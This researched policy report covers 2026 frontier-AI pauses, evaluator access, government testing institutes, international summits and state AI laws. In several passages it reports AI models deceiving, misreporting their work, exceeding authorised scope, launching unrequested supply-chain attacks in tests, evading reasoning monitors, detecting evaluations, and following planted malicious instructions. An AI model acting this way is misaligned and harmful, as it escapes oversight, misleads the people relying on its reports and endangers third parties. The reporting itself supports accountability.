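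Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and pledged to match Anthropic on evaluators. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to an ANI report that month. Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter four months before he announced xAI, so his agreement is weak evidence of what his company will do. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He cited Meta's delay of a Muse model, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay supports the view that a company can be careful without coordinating with others, but it provides little evidence about companies that choose not to be careful.

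Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, became one of the industry's leading opponents of a slowdown. Most AI companies use Nvidia's chips, so he has a direct financial interest in more training. Amodei and Altman also have an interest in a coordinated slowdown, because each would risk falling behind if he slowed down alone.

### What came of the evaluator pledges

Anthropic has done more than OpenAI to keep its pledge. On 15 October 2026, it said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may object to these publicly, according to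 *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA.

These terms are fairly good evidence that METR had influence. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. A person familiar with the talks then said that Anthropic had become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published proposals that included private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. The incidents explain why Anthropic wanted an outside check, but not why the terms let METR publicly dispute a redaction.

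Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

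OpenAI's agreements of 16 November fall further short of employee-like access. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Even so, thezvi gives OpenAI credit for choosing credible assessors when nobody forced it to.

### Who or what caused the pauses

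OpenAI had announced its two-week pause and restarted its largest run before Coxon resigned or Amodei published his essay, so neither event can explain the August pauses. They could have affected only the decisions OpenAI made in September and later.

The incidents are the main explanation for these decisions. OpenAI stopped some work right after the Hugging Face attack and stopped again when a research model gained internet access in September. It would have had strong reasons to stop even without a safety team. The agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems, so continued testing might have exposed the company to further damage. Meta's delay also suggests that a company does not need a strong safety culture to hold back a model it considers insecure.

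Legal exposure probably gave OpenAI another reason to be careful. thezvi lists a lawsuit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a subpoena from California's attorney general, and a Federal Trade Commission investigation that also covers Anthropic. His list dates from after Coxon's resignation, but OpenAI's lawyers could have foreseen such actions as soon as they learned of the attack. A second break-in during unchanged tests would have been very hard to defend in court. However, legal exposure doesn't explain why OpenAI chose the particular precautions it did.

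Safety staff can claim more credit for the form that OpenAI's response took. Three details are difficult to explain by the attack alone:

- OpenAI slowed Astra because it might cross a threshold in the company's written safety rules, before the model had caused any known incident.
- When it moved research work to more secure systems, it gave priority to work on safety and alignment.
- It kept its largest run on hold until it had more evidence of aligned behaviour, as well as better security.

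The detail about Astra is the most persuasive because the rule existed before the attack. Without the rule, managers could have treated Astra's skill at hacking as a selling point and added protections only at release. But the attack made the rule easier to enforce. OpenAI wrote that the two events together had "added urgency" to its work on safeguards, so the company itself did not separate their effects.

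OpenAI's planned share sales do little to explain its decision, because a company that needs investors might pause to avoid another scandal or hurry to show them a better product. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock-market listing until 2027.

### Tracing the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

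OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to explain than the pauses, because the company named the behaviour it objected to. It had applied a similar standard to the previous model. On 1 September OpenAI said that it had paid particular attention to whether GPT-6 Astra respected security restrictions and stayed within its authorised scope. One of its tests drew on the Hugging Face attack and gave models a chance to cheat by attacking systems outside their task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of trials run without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

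GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Researchers flagged the problem before OpenAI abandoned the launch, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

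OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September, the day before its annual developers' conference. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. These were the faults the tests had found. The evidence therefore links OpenAI's stated reasons to the test results, the researchers' warning and a standard the company was already using.

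How managers reached the decision remains unknown. If an executive wanted to release the model and safety staff or the Safety and Security Committee prevented it, this was a clear case of influence. If everyone agreed at once, the testers supplied the information but faced no opposition. An assessment that OpenAI and Transluce plan to carry out in early 2027 might provide better evidence about such decisions, because Transluce would learn how test results affect releases.

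Managers also had commercial reasons to agree. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product for businesses that want to delegate tasks to it. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less readily on difficult tasks, which would have appealed to customers, but OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which had been available for less than four weeks. The company was also in the middle of its September pause, when launching a less obedient model would have looked reckless.

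The release of GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later casts some doubt on how strict the standard was. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitoring of its reasoning. The first fault is similar to one of the reasons OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI may have reduced the problem enough to justify a release, but a comparison with GPT-6 Astra cannot show how much the new model improved on GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain had said that safety and alignment involve a trade-off, which suggests that OpenAI weighs such faults against a model's benefits and does not treat any one of them as disqualifying.

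OpenAI's testers probably changed the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, since the company had no other evident reason to cancel the planned launch. But OpenAI had relatively little to lose by agreeing with them, so the case does not show whether they could stop the release of a model that the company badly needed.

### What the pauses cost

OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not give a total. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The monitoring is a continuing expense, but its overhead of about 20 percent applies only to the model activity that OpenAI monitors, not to all of its computing power.

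The larger loss may be research time, because AI agents now do so much of the work. In mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, a group of 100 researchers uses 310 agent-workdays each working day, and would have lost about 2,480 if all its agents had stopped for the eight working days of the September pause. The actual loss was presumably smaller, since less capable models could continue working. If agents' share of the work keeps growing, a pause of the same length will set a company's research back further each time, and managers will find it harder to agree to one.

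The pauses did little to delay the product that customers were waiting for. OpenAI restarted its held run on 28 August and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The September release did not depend on that restart, because the held run was for later versions of Astra. OpenAI had, however, delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the model's protections. It released its next flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public after rating it High for AI self-improvement, as thezvi notes.

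OpenAI's competitive position weakened that autumn. On an index of general ability compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra scored about 57. By mid-November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 60 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 65. GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 62 put OpenAI ahead of Google but not Anthropic, according to Mynavi News. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra may explain some of that gap, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how the model would have scored.

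OpenAI paused training twice without its rivals stopping at the same time, and it remained one of the leading developers. This disproves the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop on its own. But the pauses lasted only 25 days in total, far short of the six months the 2023 letter called for. OpenAI also faced problems that its engineers could repair quickly, such as weak isolation between its test systems and the internet. It has not yet had to choose between releasing a valuable model and waiting indefinitely because nobody knows how to make the model behave.

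Anthropic's six-week delay is a somewhat harder test because it is longer. Anthropic announced it in the same month that its own shares began trading and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic led OpenAI by three points on the index, so it could slow down without immediately giving up first place.

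## Government testing institutes and AI summits since 2023

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to stop and resume training. Three years earlier, the American and British governments had begun setting up outside checks on such decisions. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Over the next three days Vice President Kamala Harris announced an American AI Safety Institute, and Rishi Sunak hosted the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park and launched a British institute with the same name.

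### Biden's executive order and its revocation

The order mainly required frontier developers to report what they were doing. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. Companies had to tell the Commerce Department if they were training or planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They also had to describe how they protected the model's weights and hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as genomes, the threshold was 10²³ operations.

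The research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4. The general threshold was five times higher, so it applied mainly to the next generation of models. The order also required owners of computing clusters to report any with a theoretical top speed of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the general threshold in less than 12 days.

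The order did not let officials stop a release, even if a company reported alarming test results to the Commerce Department. But the reporting requirement gave officials information that companies could otherwise have refused to share. In January 2024 the White House said that it had used its powers to compel these reports, but it did not publish them. That September the Commerce Department proposed to collect them every quarter.

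Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This ended the duty to report, and the Commerce Department never finished its rule on quarterly reporting. Much of officials' existing work stayed in use, including technical guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. The American testing institute, part of NIST, also survived because the order had not itself created it.

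Safety advocates lost a binding rule that day. Republicans had already promised to repeal the order in their July 2024 platform, saying it hindered innovation and promoted left-wing ideas, so the loss did not result from an argument in Washington that winter. The rule was weak from the start because it depended on an executive order, which a later president could revoke. Congress had discussed AI legislation in 2023 and 2024 but had not put any such duty into law.

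### The two institutes compared

The British and American institutes began with the same name and nearly the same job, but by late 2026 they had little else in common. Most of what is known about the American institute's recent condition comes from the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published that November.

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name | AI Safety Institute (2023), AI Security Institute (2025) | AI Safety Institute (2023), Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2025), Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (2026) |
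| Mandate | Research and tests on severe risks; since 2025, no work on bias or freedom of speech | Tests and voluntary standards; since 2025, also resisting foreign regulation of American technology |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | "Tiny", according to the Associated Press, with recent departures |
| Leadership | Technical leaders recruited from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | No permanent director since July 2026 |
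| Legal power | Cannot demand a model or block its release | Cannot demand a model or block its release |
| Access before release | By agreement with companies | By agreement with companies |
| Publications | Still publishes research and test results | Stopped publishing its test results in 2026 |

The name changes are the best-known evidence of a retreat. In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) allows that the British change could be mostly branding, but notes that the institute also gave up its 2023 plan to study bias and misinformation. Dropping that plan was a loss for the AI ethics camp, but not for those who worry mainly about catastrophe, since the institute kept working on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

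In the United States, the institute's purpose changed along with its name. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the change in June 2025, complaining that national security had been used as a pretext for regulation. His department told CAISI to guard against foreign rules that the department considered burdensome. CAISI continued its technical work, and that September it reported that agents built on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted where they would find them. This was a real safety finding, and it also suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI. Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which probably explains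 the institute's latest name.

The institutes differ more in funding than in name. CAISSI's annual budget is within the range that experts estimate OpenAI spent on computing power to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Testing is also taking more work. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. Testers now need to examine every step, because an agent can make a serious mistake and still reach the right result.

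### The American institute moves towards the White House

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of particular AI systems.

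In October a White House official told The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. CNA's report on the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, adds that six months earlier Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. The White House therefore became involved around the time of the April dismissal, well before the Hugging Face attack. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

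Some people think the move could help. Officials who work near the president may find it easier to get money and have their findings read before a decision. The White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. If a test showed that a new model could attack power stations, a private warning to Kratsios might well achieve more than a technical report on a website.

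Critics fear that the White House will soften or hide results that embarrass the industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also sees a broader shift towards treating model safety as a matter of national security, which gives less attention to consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Logan Koepke of the civil rights nonprofit Upturn asked what government testers are for if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside firms. Government testers have an advantage over outside firms because a company cannot end their contract, but they lose much of that advantage if nobody outside the administration sees their findings.

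The hoped-for money had not arrived by November. OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more funds and support, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law. The move gives safety-minded testers inside CAISSI better access to decision-makers but less independence. Whether this gives them influence depends on what Kratsios and Cairncross do with the results, and the centre no longer publishes enough for outsiders to tell.

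### What British tests have changed

Companies made promises at Bletchley, but the British institute did not immediately get access to their models. Politico reported in April 2024 that three of the four leading developers had yet to let it test their newest models before release. Two months later, Anthropic gave the institute early access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The British and American institutes then jointly tested an updated version of that model and, later, OpenAI's o1.

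The best evidence that these tests changed anything comes from accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2025. OpenAI said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of ways around its protections against biological misuse, and that it had made fixes in response. American testers had also found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI repaired them within one business day. Anthropic said that government testers had found a way to disguise harmful requests so that its filters missed them, and that it had redesigned the filters instead of blocking only that trick. Both companies benefit from looking cooperative, but they named specific weaknesses and repairs, and the weaknesses would presumably have lasted longer without outside testing.

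The institute's 2026 work has mostly shown capabilities growing quickly. In May, its researchers estimated in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of tasks that models could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every 4.2 months, or growing sevenfold a year. A June study with Oxford researchers, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and raised nearly three times as much in donations as professional canvassers.

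According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network with the company's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. Nobody had asked it to, and the targets were outside its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs.

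OpenAI's own test had ranked the two models the other way round, with Sol often attempting unauthorised attacks and Astra never attempting them. The tests posed different situations, and the British figure is for completed attacks, which a more capable model will manage more often. But someone who had seen only OpenAI's result would have concluded that Astra no longer strayed outside its task. This is a good argument for a tester that the developer does not choose.

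It is much less clear that the finding affected the release. OpenAI began rolling Astra out on 3 September, and the British result became public on 28 September. OpenAI may have strengthened the model's protections after a private warning, or it may already have planned to. It cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, on the day the result came out, but because of faults its own staff had found in that model. British testing is known to have led to repairs to safeguards, but not to the cancellation of any release.

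The institute could not have blocked Astra, because Britain has no law on frontier models. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would legislate to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and to give the institute independence from ministers. The government's list of AI measures in September 2026 still contained no frontier AI bill. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a broad AI law and a single regulator. British safety advocates can point to a well-funded institute with skilled staff, but companies still decide whether to let it test their models.

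### From Bletchley to Delhi

Over time, the hosts of the international AI summits invited more countries and asked them to commit to less on severe risks.

| Summit | What governments signed | Major powers that did not sign | What companies promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | A warning of possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" (28 countries and the EU) | None | To let some governments test models before release |
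| Seoul, May 2024 | A plan to agree on thresholds for severe risks (27 countries and the EU) | China | To publish safety frameworks and stop if they could not keep risks within limits |
| Paris, February 2025 | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI (about 60 countries) | The United States and Britain | Mainly large investments |
| Delhi, February 2026 | A declaration on spreading AI's benefits (nearly 90 countries and organisations) | None | To share data on how people use AI and test models in more languages |

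Bletchley's organisers got both the United States and China to sign a warning about advanced AI, which was unusual, but the declaration committed neither country to a particular measure. The Seoul summit drew less publicity but produced more specific commitments. Sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

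Google DeepMind already had a safety framework, but Meta published its first only a week before the Paris summit opened. Meta probably did so because of the Seoul promise, given the framework's timing and content. The idea began with Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, and Anthropic adopted it in its 2023 policy before it reached Meta, whose leaders had shown little interest in it. This influence is fairly well documented, but the result was a published document, and each company set its own thresholds. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and removed its general promise to stop, which is hard to reconcile with what it signed in Seoul, but no government could penalise the company.

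At the Paris summit, the French hosts focused mostly on investment. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and the United States refused to sign the final statement. Britain also refused, but for a nearly opposite reason. Its government said the text was vague about global governance and did too little to address national security, so its refusal does not show indifference to danger. Britain had, however, lost control of the agenda it had set 15 months earlier.

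The French change of direction began before Trump's election, so it was not simply a response to him. Kraus points out that France opposed strict European rules for general-purpose models in late 2023, a year before the American election, although it had proposed regulating them 18 months earlier. In the meantime, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been President Macron's digital affairs minister, and he warned that costly rules could kill the company. Kraus does not have direct evidence that O changed Macron's mind, but the order of events is consistent with it, and suggests that a government may become less cautious once it has a national AI company to protect.

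By the Delhi summit, the summit declaration had become general enough for the United States, Britain and China all to sign. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. Signing didn't contradict that position because the declaration was voluntary. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

### Are democracies retreating?

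In August 2025, Kraus made the broadest case that there had been a retreat from AI safety. He began with a statement on AI from the Group of Seven (G7), a group of large democratic economies, that did not contain the word "safety". In 2023 the G7 had asked developers, in a code of conduct, to test for biological dangers and for models that could copy themselves. He found similar changes elsewhere. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, companies had promised to limit AI's effects on elections, but nobody replaced the pledge when it expired. NATO leaders moved from writing standards for responsible use to planning to adopt new technology within 24 months of identifying a need.

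He blames Trump's return for much of this, along with competition with China, lobbying, and evidence that AI was useful and profitable. American influence had earlier favored caution. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, said the G7 code drew heavily on the voluntary commitments companies had made to the White House. If the caution in such texts depends on which US administration is in office, they are a poor measure of what other democracies want.

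Another weakness of counting words is that some of Kraus's examples concern bias, elections or ethics, and a government can drop those subjects while spending more on tests for biological weapons, as Britain roughly did. Kraus also lists evidence against his thesis, including joint tests by several national institutes and a first AI dialogue between Britain and China, but judges that such efforts were becoming the exception.

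The International AI Safety Report has continued despite the change in tone. The governments at Bletchley commissioned it as a shared summary of the science, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, has chaired it throughout. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition in January 2025, with a panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and international organisations. In the second edition, published shortly before the Delhi summit, Bengio and colleagues reported that 12 companies had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. They also warned that models had become more likely to recognise when someone was testing them, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

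The report gives safety advocates a lasting platform, and its international backing makes its warnings harder to dismiss as one faction's opinion. Its mandate bars policy recommendations, which keeps governments willing to support it but makes its effect on their decisions almost impossible to trace. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second, according to Time magazine.

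Talks between the United States and China fit Kraus's account less well. Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but little followed. In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Anthropic had made that danger concrete the month before, when it decided to withhold Mythos.

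Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House account emphasized a smaller point, that both men would call the technology "super intelligence".

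Bessent described a more substantial plan on 10 November. He expected the two countries to alert each other directly to serious incidents and to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Safety advocates have long wanted both, but no public evidence shows that Bessent got the ideas from them, and two governments that fear hackers and accidental conflict could easily think of them on their own. The American side would presumably need CAISSI's expertise for such an exchange, so the centre's small budget and lack of a director are a practical problem for the president's own diplomacy.

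Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese summary of the meeting promised closer cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent then told CNBC the leaders had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation that uses AI. That would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But neither government put the agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so its exact terms are unknown.

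The dialogue counts against the claim that the American government has stopped caring about severe risks from AI. It is much weaker evidence against Kraus, who was discussing cooperation among many countries. During the same trip, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. He has been willing to negotiate with China over shared dangers but has refused common rules that would bind American companies. The two countries' rivalry also limits their cooperation. The Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said afterwards that America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

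## State laws on advanced AI, from California's veto to Illinois's audits

Neither Britain's testing institute nor its American counterpart can block a model's release, and Congress has passed no law on frontier models. The binding American rules come from California, New York and Illinois. All three states built on SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

### What SB 1047 would have required

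State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The first draft would have required developers to make a "positive safety determination" before releasing their most powerful models, according to *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025). The version that reached Newsom that August covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, the same computing threshold as in Biden's executive order. It also covered some modified versions of these models if the extra training cost more than $10 million.

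The bill defined "critical harm" as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, for example from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on a power grid. A developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm, and in particular to:

- publish a safety plan and follow it
- be able to shut the model down completely, even during training
- withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
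- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours.

The attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat. The penalty would have been up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model that needed $100 million of computing power, the maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have had to check who their customers were. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the system.

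In California, outside groups can sponsor a bill by helping to write it and lobbying for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. One of those changes stopped the attorney general from seeking penalties before any harm or imminent threat, so the bill Newsom vetoed was already weaker than its sponsors had wanted.

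OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the California bill. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models. California's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, said the bill would have stifled innovation. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, eight of the state's members of Congress also intervened. Lima-Strong thinks criticism from federal politicians such as Nancy Pelosi hurt the bill's chances.

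### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost. He warned that this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. A large model would face strict rules even when it did something harmless. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he wanted the law to consider whether a system worked in high-risk settings, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

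A year later the governor signed a law with the same computing threshold, so the threshold alone can hardly explain the veto. He may have minded it less when the duties attached to it were lighter. The *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) also notes that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests he was thinking about the state's economy. The companies' lobbying and his own convictions both favored a veto, and nothing he has published shows how much each influenced him.

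### The laws that passed

**California's SB 53.** After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend something better. One of the group's leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group called for "targeted interventions", and Wiener changed his new bill, SB 53, to fit its report. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored this bill too. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

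SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. If an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The law bars developers from retaliating against employees who report serious dangers.

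The law requires a large developer to explain "whether and how" it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. These are risks that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law does not set a level of safety that models must meet, but once a developer has published a framework, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for breaking it. Only the attorney general can sue, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*.

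Legislators had softened the bill before Newsom signed it by removing a requirement for outside audits starting in 2030. A late amendment also let companies below the revenue threshold publish only general safety information, according to a Politico report relayed by Liberal.gr's *Οι νομοθέτες της Καλιφόρνια ψήφισαν νομοσχέδιο για την ασφάλεια της ΑΙ*. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

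**New York's RAISE Act.** In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill written by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 1047, it barred releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It allowed penalties of $10 million, rising to $30 million for later violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it, and she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

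New York's amended RAISE Act took much of its new text from SB 53, California's compromise, which made it weaker than the version New York's legislature had passed. The amendments dropped the ban on dangerous releases and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. The penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York kept its own 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and an office in its Department of Financial Services will assess large developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

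Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois House had approved it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to NBC News figures repeated by the blog anintent.pages.dev. Its revenue threshold, 72-hour deadline and penalties of $1 million and $3 million match New York's. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of each large developer, starting in January 2028. The law also sets rules on auditors' competence, their conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

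The auditors will check whether a company has followed its own standards (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026), so a company with vague standards could pass easily. Even this check is missing from OpenAI's voluntary agreements with outside assessors.

**California's SB 813 and AB 1405.** Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a system in which independent verification organisations assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity. As CIO Dive describes them, neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor, so neither contains a computing threshold or incident deadline like those in SB 53. California statutes normally take effect the following January. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813. According to the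 California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, AI safety groups supported the bill and technology trade associations opposed it. The committee's own amendments were minor.

### Was the veto a defeat or a delay?

The table shows what happened to SB 1047's main provisions. The California column combines SB 53 with the two laws of September 2026.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California | New York | Illinois | Outcome |
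|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers of models that cost over $100 million | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Changed |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Returned |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 72 hours | Returned |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Returned in two states |
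| Annual outside audit | From 2026 | No | No | From 2028 | Returned in one state |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | No | Office in the financial regulator | No | Returned in one state |
| Ban on unreasonably dangerous releases | Yes | No | No | No | Did not return |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No | Did not return |
| Customer checks by computing providers | Yes | No | No | No | Did not return |
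| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Returned, much smaller |
| State registry of auditors | No | Yes | No | No | New |

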